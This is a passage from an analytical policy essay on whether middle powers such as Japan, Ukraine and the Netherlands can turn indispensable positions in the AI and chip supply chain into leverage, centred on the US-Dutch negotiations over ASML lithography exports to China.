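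Akabane objects that Japan has almost no companies that need such chips. The buyers make smartphones, AI servers and data centres, and most are American. Rapidus opened a marketing subsidiary in California in 2024, but had not disclosed specific target customers when he wrote in April 2026. It will also depend on ASML for its EUV machines and compete for them with TSMC and Samsung. He concludes that the project places Japan in the middle of a chain that runs from the Netherlands to the United States, and does little to secure Japan's supply.

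This is a good argument if the goal is autonomy. Yamada, however, classes Rapidus under indispensability, which does not require customers at home. ASML's biggest customers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Indispensability does require that customers cannot go elsewhere, and those of Rapidus could. Even if everything works, an American chip designer could choose between TSMC, Samsung and Rapidus. Akabane himself sees the main benefit as a wider choice of suppliers for companies such as Apple and Nvidia. In the earlier example based on Clayton and colleagues' formula, a seller with a tenth of the market had almost no power, but its arrival halved the power of the dominant seller. Rapidus could therefore weaken TSMC's position without giving Japan much power of its own.

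Akabane leaves open a better outcome. Japanese carmakers may need 2-nanometre chips for self-driving cars within ten years, and Rapidus could specialise in them, which would help Japan's autonomy.

#### Where Japan is already hard to replace

Japan's best claim to indispensability is in chip materials and equipment. Its companies sell about half of the world's chipmaking materials and more than 30 percent of the equipment. In VerWey's list of known suppliers of parts and materials for EUV lithography, the only two for mask blanks are the Japanese firms AGC and Hoya. A mask blank is the plate that a manufacturer etches with the circuit pattern. Japan failed to build an EUV machine, but it makes mask blanks, which the machine needs to print chips.

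These industries developed alongside Japan's own chipmakers from the 1960s and stayed competitive when the chipmakers declined, so the party was naming an existing strength in its report.

Japan's past industrial policy gives little reason for confidence that the state can pick the next indispensable position. *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* (Armstrong and Urata, 2026) cites research on the years 1955 to 1990 which found that the state mostly supported inefficient sectors with slow productivity growth, and found no evidence that the support raised productivity in the sectors that did well. A government seeking indispensability rather than productivity might keep a small niche at a loss for strategic reasons. But it would still have to guess which products foreigners will be unable to replace, and that seems at least as hard as guessing which industries will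 grow.

Success can also provoke a reaction. By the mid-1980s, after a state-led research programme, Japanese firms held about half of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The United States, an ally, then pressed Japan into a 1986 agreement that constrained Japanese firms' pricing, and South Korean producers benefited.

### Xi Jinping's speech

Xi Jinping set out a similar pair of aims for China eight months before the Japanese report, in a speech on 10 April 2020 to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that steers economic policy. The text is available in Chinese and English as *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (Xi, 2020). He said the pandemic had been a stress test that exposed hidden risks in China's supply chains.

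His defensive aim was to build, in areas that affect national security, a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running in an extreme situation. Every important product should have at least one alternative source. His other aim was to build on China's strengths by extending its lead in high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment, and by developing some "assassin's mace" technologies, an expression for a weapon that can defeat a stronger opponent. He also wanted China to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China".

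Xi then explains what the dependence is for, but the English translation is probably wrong. It reads "deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". The Chinese phrase is 对外方人为断供的强有力反制和威慑能力, which most naturally means a strong ability to retaliate against and deter deliberate supply cutoffs by foreigners. The English version therefore turns preparation for foreign cutoffs into a threat to cut foreigners off. The Chinese reading also fits the speech better, since Xi goes on to say that China must oppose the politicisation and weaponisation of supply chains.

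The correction matters more for when China would act than for what it could do. Beijing would have to retaliate against a cutoff by withholding something foreigners need, and it could withhold the same thing without being cut off first. A foreign government that reads the Chinese text correctly has some reason to think Xi's stated purpose is defensive, but no guarantee that Beijing will keep to it. Beijing imposed the rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 in a dispute that was largely about tariffs.

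The speech is good evidence of an aim but poor evidence that planning creates indispensable positions. The sectors Xi listed do not include the inputs China has used most effectively as leverage, and he did not mention rare earths or gallium. China's hold on rare earths was strong enough to alarm Japan in 2010, ten years before he spoke.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine's army acquired its enormous record of drone combat through years of war with Russia, not through a plan to gain bargaining power. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would open this record to others for training AI models. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) set out the terms in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*.

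Ukraine is offering millions of drone videos and other battlefield data to Ukrainian companies and allied nations. Partners may train models on the data but may not take the videos away. A centre inside the defence ministry manages the datasets, so Kyiv can change or withdraw a partner's access. Steckler and Winter-Levy mention no price, and they think Ukraine's immediate aim is to keep American military support.

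The data is valuable for training drones that can keep working when jammed. Electronic jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, causing many missions to fail. A drone that can steer itself and follow its target does not need the link. To train the software for this, developers need footage of real strikes and of real targets trying to escape. The United States has little of it. Its combat recordings, like Israel's, come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker opponents. Ukraine's footage shows a war between two large armies that both use drones on a huge scale, and soldiers with combat experience have labelled it.

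The ban on taking the videos away is the deliberate part of the strategy. A country that hands over a dataset can sell it only once, because the buyer then no longer needs the seller. If the data stays in Ukraine and new footage arrives every day, partners have a reason to keep coming back. They can presumably go on using models they have already trained, so Ukraine's leverage comes more from new footage than from footage they have already used. Fast change on the battlefield strengthens that leverage by making old footage outdated, but it also means that Ukraine's archive would lose much of its value soon after the fighting stopped.

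Ukraine also fails one of the conditions for leverage described earlier, that the seller would really cut off the supply. It depends on the United States far more than the United States depends on its videos, and Steckler and Winter-Levy say that openly threatening to withhold them would probably be self-defeating. Ukraine can instead make itself more useful, and so harder to abandon. President Zelenskyy has been more demanding with the Gulf states, asking for substantial funding and technology in return for the help they want against Iranian drones. If Kyiv asks for too much, its partners may invest in alternatives such as synthetic data, which is improving quickly.

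By the strict definition, Ukraine did not cultivate this position, since it did not fight the war to collect data. But it recognized that the data was valuable and set terms to retain that value.

### Advice to specialise

Several policy institutes now advise middle powers to look for positions of this kind. In this debate, a middle power is a state with real economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China across all of AI. Chatham House, a British institute, lists specialisation as one of four paths. The others are aligning with a superpower, pooling resources with similar states, and using several suppliers to avoid depending on any one.

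A government that specialises should first look for niches in the supply chain where it already has strengths. It should then concentrate investment on one or two of them and give itself the power to block foreign takeovers of the firms involved. Finally, it should trade what it has for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. Chatham House gives DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, as a cautionary example. Many people saw the sale at the time as a sign of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now calls the failure to keep the company onshore a major strategic loss.

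This advice probably would not have produced ASML. An audit of Dutch strengths in 1984 would have found a company with no market share and a first machine whose oil-based system tended to leak. An industry executive told ASML at its first conference that the race was already over. Chatham House concedes that nobody knows which firms will be the ASMLs of the 2030s.

The advice on takeovers is harder to reconcile with ASML's history. ASML grew by buying foreign firms, first Silicon Valley Group and then, for $2.5 billion, California's Cymer, which makes its light sources. It also sold almost a quarter of itself to foreign customers when it needed money. If Washington had blocked the purchase of Silicon Valley Group in 2001, ASML would have lost its advantage in selling to Intel, and the United States might still have a lithography company, though that company might also have gone bankrupt.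 Each country has a reason to protect its promising firms, but if all of them do, a small country's firm will find it much harder to assemble what it needs.

The Tony Blair Institute puts more weight on timing. In *Technological Chokepoints*, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) ask three questions about any technology: how dependent a country is on others for it, how much it matters, and whether the government can realistically change anything. For cloud computing in Britain, the answer to the last question is no. Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of the British market, Britain accounts for only about 3 percent of world demand, and the home-grown provider UKCloud has already collapsed. They advise accepting the dependence in this case and limiting the damage with common technical standards.

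Sim and colleagues are more hopeful about quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small systems to do some calculations that ordinary computers cannot manage. Large, reliable machines are unlikely before 2030, and five designs are still competing. European firms are strong in parts of the supply chain such as lasers and extreme cooling. Sim and colleagues want the European Union to build on these strengths now, before the market settles, and to rely on allies for some finished systems. Liu (2026) similarly argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers gain more from partnerships around complementary strengths than from pursuing independence.

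Early entry is cheaper, but it means choosing before anyone knows which design will win. In 1997, for example, EUV ranked fourth among the competing lithography designs. Sim and colleagues propose that governments use their purchasing to keep several designs viable. Their emphasis on components may be the better answer, because a firm that makes a part several rival designs need does not have to guess the winner. Japan's success with EUV materials after losing the contest to build the machine is an encouraging precedent.

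### Positions that governments overlook

An audit of strengths would be useful if governments do not know what they have, and some evidence suggests they don't. Researchers at Cambridge have divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares these elements with 117 policy and regulatory documents from the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and most of the 47 countries and territories it covers.

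About a third of all the mentions in these documents concern four elements: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data is kept, and national or specialised datasets. About a third of the 137 elements are never mentioned. Liu and Turobov find that policymakers tend to notice the finished product, such as a large language model, and to miss the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind it. In some countries, the positions named in policy differ from the positions the country holds.

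The finding shows where governments direct their attention, but a ministry may deal with a material in a mining or trade policy outside the 117 documents. Counting elements also weights them equally, although a country with a single position like EUV lithography has more leverage than one with ten positions that others could easily fill.

Liu and Turobov also distinguish between companies headquartered in a country and work done on its territory, which people often conflate when they say that a country "has" part of the supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's own companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing. Neither a company's headquarters nor local activity gives the government control by itself.

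The difference affects what a government can plan for. TSMC has a factory in Japan, but it owns more than 80 percent of the company that runs the factory, and design and packaging still take place in Taiwan. The Japanese government has bought a commitment to produce there for more than ten years, but it has no say over where TSMC builds its most advanced plants. DeepMind, similarly, began in Britain and now belongs to an American company.

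ASML is headquartered in the Netherlands but makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and the light source relies on a laser from the German firm Trumpf and on Cymer in San Diego. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine, but it needs the cooperation of Germany and the United States to keep the company able to build one.

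## Influence: what the Netherlands gained from ASML

Governments hope that an indispensable position will bring them protection and also some influence over what more powerful states decide. If any company can give its government that influence, it should be ASML, because no other supplier in the AI chain is as hard to replace.

American and Dutch officials tested how much leverage ASML gave the Netherlands between 2022 and 2024, when they negotiated over which of its machines Chinese chipmakers could buy. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 preview of a longer paper, is the fullest account of the talks. It is by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who signs with a first name only and used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Dylan spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials from both governments who took part, then sorted their answers into categories,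 such as the sources of Dutch leverage. Dylan treats ASML as a "most likely" case, reasoning that if the strongest chokepoint gave its government little leverage, weaker ones should give even less.

### Two years of talks

The negotiators were not arguing about EUV machines, which ASML says it has never shipped to China. Its licence to sell them there expired in June 2019, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, never granted a new one. *Small state influence in high stakes games* (van Veen, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University, reports that the Dutch defence ministry had its own objections, warning in 2020 that the machines would help China develop better weapons.

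The talks concerned ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. These print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. They are the best machines a Chinese factory can use if it cannot get EUV, and Nikon is the only other company that makes them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment. It then asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules, since their companies could otherwise have supplied what American firms no longer could. Dutch ministers sounded confident in public. In November, foreign trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said Washington could not simply impose changes on the Netherlands "because the Americans need us too."

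President Biden raised the DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached a deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines. Neither government published the terms. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that some terms might never become public, because the Dutch could quietly start refusing licences they used to consider case by case.

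In June 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for the most precise DUV immersion machines, those that line up one layer of a circuit with the layer beneath it to within 1.50 nanometres. ASML had three such models, the 2000i, 2050i and 2100i. But in September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November.

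In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to require an American licence for machines with an error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to factories that made advanced chips. This covered two more ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, although ASML is Dutch and builds them in the Netherlands. American export law usually reaches a foreign product only if American content makes up more than a quarter of it. For these machines Washington lowered the threshold to zero, so a single American part was enough.

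In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences for the 2050i and 2100i. American officials also wanted ASML to stop repairing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, and Fortune (2024) reported in April that they were sending a delegation to the Netherlands.

In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the 1970i and 1980i. Because the Dutch rule now matched the American one, the American rule no longer applied. The Dutch regained the right to decide on each sale by adopting a restriction that Washington had imposed eleven months earlier. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

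### Signs of Dutch leverage

The former officials' answers support the view that the Netherlands would not have imposed these controls when it did without American pressure. It had a lot to lose, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and made 70 percent of its DUV immersion sales that year to China. Since the two governments wanted different things, any American concession could be a sign of Dutch leverage.

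The United States restricted its own companies first. Its October 2022 controls put American equipment makers, above all Lam Research, at a disadvantage. They also addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American machines for coating and etching wafers were helping Chinese firms make up for the EUV machines they could not buy. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, publicly called the controls a "down payment". One former official told Dylan they were a "bet" that the Dutch would then agree quickly.

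The Dutch also gained time. ASML kept shipping its best DUV machines for about a year after the January 2023 deal, and China's share of its total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 may have suited the Dutch government in one respect, because it could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

Besides the chokepoint, the interviewees credited this influence to a small team of Dutch officials who could argue about technical details, close cooperation between the government and ASML, and the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser. A government without a monopoly could have had all three, although Washington would have had less reason to listen.

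### Signs that it was weak

Dylan explains each of these gains in a way that gives the Netherlands less credit. The United States would not have restricted its own firms unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, so the apparent Dutch delay was partly planned. Washington had not accepted the extra shipments to China. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials found out about them, and a former American official said the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

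Many of the former American officials regretted being so patient. They could have used the foreign direct product rule throughout the talks, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. One called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to apply.

Two reasons for holding back stood out. Some officials worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American components, which would weaken American leverage in the long run. The more important reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances and wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. No former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait.

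None of the former officials mentioned ASML's machines as a threat, though they could easily have said that they did not want to endanger supplies to Intel or TSMC. They have some reason to remember their restraint as a choice rather than as caution, but a Dutch cutoff may also have seemed too unlikely to think about. One interviewee said the idea of the Dutch retaliating was "sort of hard to imagine". The interviews show that having ASML was not enough by itself to make American officials afraid, but not how Washington would have reacted to a threat, since the Dutch do not seem to have made one.

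The earlier bargaining model helps to reconcile the two readings. Washington wanted Dutch consent in these talks, and its outside option was to impose the controls without it. An imposed rule would have kept most of the same machines out of China, so Dutch bargaining power came only from the difference between a willing ally and an unwilling one. To the Biden administration, that difference was worth some delay and perhaps several dozen extra machines for China. An administration that cared less about allies would concede less.

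### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Even when Dutch law allows ASML to ship a machine to a Chinese factory, the company still needs a licence from the US Commerce Department if the foreign direct product rule covers the machine. If ASML shipped the machine without one, Washington could cut off its access to American technology, which it needs to build its machines.

ASML depends on the United States for much more than the light sources Cymer makes in San Diego. It manufactures EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and its tools for finding tiny defects in wafers come from a subsidiary in San Jose. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. Because the United States leads in chip design, almost every advanced machine contains something American. Dylan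 calls this "structural power", the political economist Susan Strange's term for the power to shape the framework in which other states and companies deal with each other.

ASML's purchases of Silicon Valley Group and Cymer left chipmakers with no alternative supplier. They also put essential parts of the company within reach of American law, which made it hard for ASML to refuse the United States.

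The Netherlands depends on the United States for more than components. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that less than one percent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. The Netherlands also relies on American military protection. If the Dutch government stopped EUV shipments, American chip designers would suffer badly, but Washington could stop ASML from building more machines and then move the dispute to defence or finance.

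### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions before control of a chokepoint gives it real leverage.

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation by the leading power, whether in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

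The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. Dylan thinks it fails the second because a cutoff would wreck ASML's business, and the interviews suggest it fails the third.

The second condition is probably too strict. It compares the two sides' losses with each other, but each government also has to compare its own loss with what the other side is asking for. The side with less to lose may still back down, as with the American tariff on Canada. A small demand from the Netherlands could succeed even if a full break would hurt the Dutch more than the Americans, as long as Washington thought there was some chance of a break.

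The third condition adds to the four conditions for leverage given earlier, because a seller may be able to bear the loss of its sales but not the buyer's response. This is the most important condition for the Netherlands, because the United States can respond in ways unrelated to lithography.

### How far the study reaches

Dylan's post does not give the number of people interviewed. Few officials were senior enough to know these talks firsthand, so the number can't be large, and one or two more interviews might have produced a different list of reasons for American restraint.

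The "most likely" reasoning also has a gap, because ASML may be the strongest chokepoint, but the Netherlands is not the state most likely to use one. It is a close ally of the United States and depends on American protection. A government with a weaker chokepoint and more willingness to accept losses might gain more. China got tariff reductions in 2025 by restricting rare earths, which are easier to replace than EUV machines.

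The subject of the talks also matters. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling certain machines to China and regarded this as vital to its national security, the kind of issue on which great powers give way least. The Dutch were not using ASML to ask for something else, such as access to American AI models or a change in how American companies develop them. Leverage that failed on exports to China might work on an issue Washington cares about less.

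In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. Casteels reports that Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with the company, and mentions no role for ASML, Europe's best-known chokepoint. ASML's position did not prevent the cutoff, but there is no sign that anyone in Europe tried to use it as leverage.

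The study's other main limit is that it covers one administration, which took office promising to repair American alliances. The years since provide a rough check.

### Pressure since 2025

For a while, the Dutch continued to answer American rules by copying them. When the United States restricted more equipment, the Netherlands tightened its own rules from April 2025 so that ASML would apply for export licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one (Tom's Hardware, *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*). This did not satisfy Washington, and in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that the United States might act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not fall in line (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

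In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would turn this threat into law. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls directly to their companies' equipment. In the text from U.S. Congress, the 150-day deadline appears under the heading "Exhaustion of diplomatic recourse". According to Casteels, the bill would bring nearly everything ASML builds under American control.

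The MATCH Act's main target is again DUV equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Under Biden, officials could decide how hard to push and how long to wait. The bill would take away most of that discretion, and with it the goodwill that had given the Dutch some room to negotiate.

American supporters of tighter controls see ASML as an instrument of American policy. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls lithography tools "an optimal choke point" in the American effort to limit China's computing power. In this plan, the United States decides when to cut off China's access to tools made in the Netherlands.

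The Dutch have responded with persuasion. In June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, went to Washington to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He called it "exceptional" for him to take Dutch concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that he warned against "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinate their AI supply chains. He might have withheld his signature until Congress softened the chip export bill, but there is no sign that he tried.

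By November the Dutch tone was sharper, and the foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress to argue that Washington risked damaging the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

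Congress had attached the bill to the annual defence budget, which almost always passes. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), the bill was almost certain to become law as long as it stayed attached. A few days later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad, needed amending and might be delayed until the following year, as reported in IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further restrictions on China.

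If Congress narrows or drops the bill, Dutch lobbying may deserve some credit, but it will be hard to say how much, because American chip companies, other allies and the White House's negotiations with Beijing also weigh against the bill. No Dutch official in these accounts threatens to delay an EUV machine for an American customer.

### Nexperia

The Netherlands had a second test in 2025, this time with China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of older, simpler chips, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. Partly because of this pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia from Wingtech. China retaliated against the company, which according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* caused widespread supply chain disruption, including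 shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico. Washington later delayed the rule.

The dispute has since moved into the courts of both countries. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

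In November a court in Amsterdam ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from its Chinese lawsuits, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. Wingtech accuses them of proposing to split off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

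The Nexperia case closely fits Dylan's third condition, because the Dutch government had the legal power to act against Wingtech and China could respond by disrupting a supply on which foreign carmakers depended. It is an imperfect test of indispensability, since the Dutch government was trying to secure a company, not demanding anything from China in return for chips. Nexperia's chips were simple, so a government that ranks its assets by technical sophistication would have put the company far below ASML, yet losing its output stopped car factories within weeks.

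### Five objections to using a chokepoint

In *The Limits of Leverage*, Ward-Jackson (writing as guywj) sympathises with Europeans who want to build chokepoints but lists five obstacles to using them. Two concern the harm to the seller. ASML sells a small number of EUV machines to a handful of markets and improves them by working closely with its leading customers, so it would lose both income and knowledge by cutting off even one market. Countries that use their companies as weapons may also discourage people from founding new ones there. The nature of the industry supports the first point well. Ward-Jackson offers no evidence for the second, though it is plausible.

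Another objection is that a cutoff pushes customers to find substitutes, so a chokepoint can be used only once. China's response to export controls supports this, but it also shows how slow substitution can be. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS reports that China's lithography industry still meets only about one percent of the country's needs, and that Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for their Chinese factories. A government could therefore use a position in lithography for several years before its customers found substitutes. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned in October 2026 that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster, though ASML has a commercial interest in saying so.

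Ward-Jackson also asks how a government can make a private company take part in such a strategy, since the two may want different things. ASML's heavy sales to China in 2023 surprised even Dutch officials.

The objection that best fits the talks is that a country with the upper hand in one area, such as lithography, may still be outmatched once finance, cloud computing and military protection enter the dispute. Ward-Jackson argues that having ASML has led to the Netherlands being pushed around more. This is probably right about the attention it gets, since Washington would have had little reason to pressure a Dutch government that controlled nothing China needed. It is less clear that the Netherlands is worse off overall, because ASML is Europe's most valuable company and supports a large network of suppliers.

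### Could a coalition do better?

Ward-Jackson does not think these obstacles are insurmountable, and several countries could reduce some of them by acting together. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that if Washington depends on Dutch cooperation to keep lithography from China, Europe has leverage. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* makes a similar claim in its title.

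Casteels accepts the reasoning but objects that it confuses Europe with the Netherlands. Under EU law each member state decides on its own export controls, and Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time. Van Veen's thesis explains why partners may be reluctant to help. ASML gives the Netherlands more bargaining power of its own but also a problem that its neighbours don't share, so they have little reason to take a position that might anger Beijing. In early 2023 Schreinemacher said she wanted to embed any controls in European policy, or at least to cooperate with France and Germany, but the Netherlands introduced its rules alone.

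The MATCH Act has given other governments more reason to join in. It would also affect the Japanese toolmakers Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Jetten criticised it in Paris beside President Macron, whose country has a large chip industry. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. These statements are still far from a joint threat.

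A real coalition would have more to bargain with. Germany and Japan also make products essential to EUV lithography, and Nikon is ASML's only rival in DUV immersion machines. If these countries refused together, Washington could not play them against one another, and it would have to spread any retaliation across several large economies. That would help with the third condition, escalation. The coalition might also ask for things other than export rules, such as safety conditions on AI development.

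A coalition would still need American light sources. Replacing them would take years, and if the coalition stopped shipments before then, it would be exposed in the same way as the Netherlands. But former American officials said they had worried about one foreign response, that allies would design American components out of their products. Threatening this is slower than threatening to stop EUV shipments, but it does the Europeans and Japanese much less harm in the meantime. They would have to do it jointly, since the Netherlands cannot pay for another light source maker like Cymer alone.

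## Who holds the leverage, the firm or its government

Companies hold most of the irreplaceable positions in the AI supply chain, and they depend on sales. A coalition that wanted to use lithography machines as leverage would need the cooperation of ASML, Nikon and Zeiss as well as their governments. A government can forbid an export, but the company signs the contracts, decides where to build, and usually knows better than any ministry what its customers could buy instead. A foreign power can therefore threaten the company directly, or threaten the government and let it deal with the company.

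### Threatening firms or threatening their government

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) work out when a great power should prefer to pressure foreign firms and when it should prefer to pressure their government. In their example, the United States tries to make a small European country give up equipment from the Chinese company Huawei by threatening to withhold an American input. In their model, some of the country's firms depend completely on that input and have no use for the Chinese technology. Others, say in telecoms, use both, and Huawei equipment becomes more useful to each of them as more of the others adopt it.

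If Washington threatens the telecoms firms one by one, each firm values Huawei equipment as if the others had already given in, which makes it worth less than it is today. The firms therefore give it up too easily from the country's point of view. A government knows that if it refuses, all its firms will go on using Huawei together, so it demands more before giving in. But a government can also order its telecoms firms to drop Huawei to protect firms in other industries. By threatening the government, Washington can use its hold over one industry to get what it wants in another.

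Let P₁ be the profit that the other industries earn from the American input, and P₂ the profit that telecoms firms earn from it. Let V be the value of Huawei equipment to the telecoms firms if all of them use it, and v its value if each expects the others to drop it. Then:

- threatening the firms removes Huawei completely if P₂ ≥ v
- threatening the government removes Huawei completely if P₁ + P₂ ≥ V

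Washington can convert any power it has left over into money. The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, with V at 10 and v at 6.

| Washington's hold over telecoms firms | P₁ | P₂ | Threatening the firms | Threatening the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 7 | Huawei goes, Washington collects 6 | Huawei goes, Washington collects 2 |
| Weak | 8 | 3 | Half of Huawei use remains, Washington collects 8 | Huawei goes, Washington collects 1 |

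Washington does better by threatening the firms when its hold is strong. When its hold is weak, it has to choose between more money and less use of Huawei, and it should threaten the firms' government if it thinks full use of Huawei would do the United States more than $14 billion of harm.

Clayton and colleagues mention ASML as a company that Washington could pressure directly or through the Dutch government, and Washington did both between 2022 and 2024. But their argument for threatening firms fits ASML badly, because it relies on many small firms that ignore their effect on one another, and ASML is a single large firm.

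The argument fits groups of countries better. Clayton and colleagues suggest treating the firms as individual European states and the government as the European Union. Each state that gives in may make holding out less attractive for the others, which gives Washington a good reason to deal with them one at a time.

The model also assumes that the threatened government does nothing in advance and can make its own firms do whatever it likes. The behavior of German chip suppliers contradicts this. *A Chip War Made in Germany* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven German companies in parts of the supply chain where Chinese firms have little or no capacity, and studies Siemens, Merck and SÜSS MicroTec in detail. All three rely heavily on American sites, suppliers and technology, so American rules can reach them. Yet they either waited until American officials ordered them to comply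 or rearranged their operations to reduce their legal exposure. Talks between Washington and Berlin had produced no formal deal by then.

Two of the three companies made only a modest part of their revenue in China. Germann and colleagues attribute the companies' reluctance to their close ties with German carmakers, which have much to lose in China if Beijing retaliates. Their explanation rests on inference from company reports and supply chain data, so it is less certain than the delays. If they are right, a company may resist pressure for the sake of its customers at home.

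### Memory

South Korea seems well placed to turn its companies' position in high-bandwidth memory into bargaining power. SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's revenue from this memory in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58 percent a quarter earlier, while Samsung's share rose from 21 to 33 percent and Micron had 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Kwon (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that the investment bank Bernstein, using export statistics, estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Competition between the two protects customers from either company, but not from the South Korean government, which can restrict both companies' exports.

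Memory is also very scarce. Revenue from DRAM, the type of chip that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory, rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, Park (2026) reports, also for iNews24. Long-term agreements limit the increase by capping the price of about half the volume. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80 percent in the third quarter, and it has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*.

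#### What Seoul has asked for

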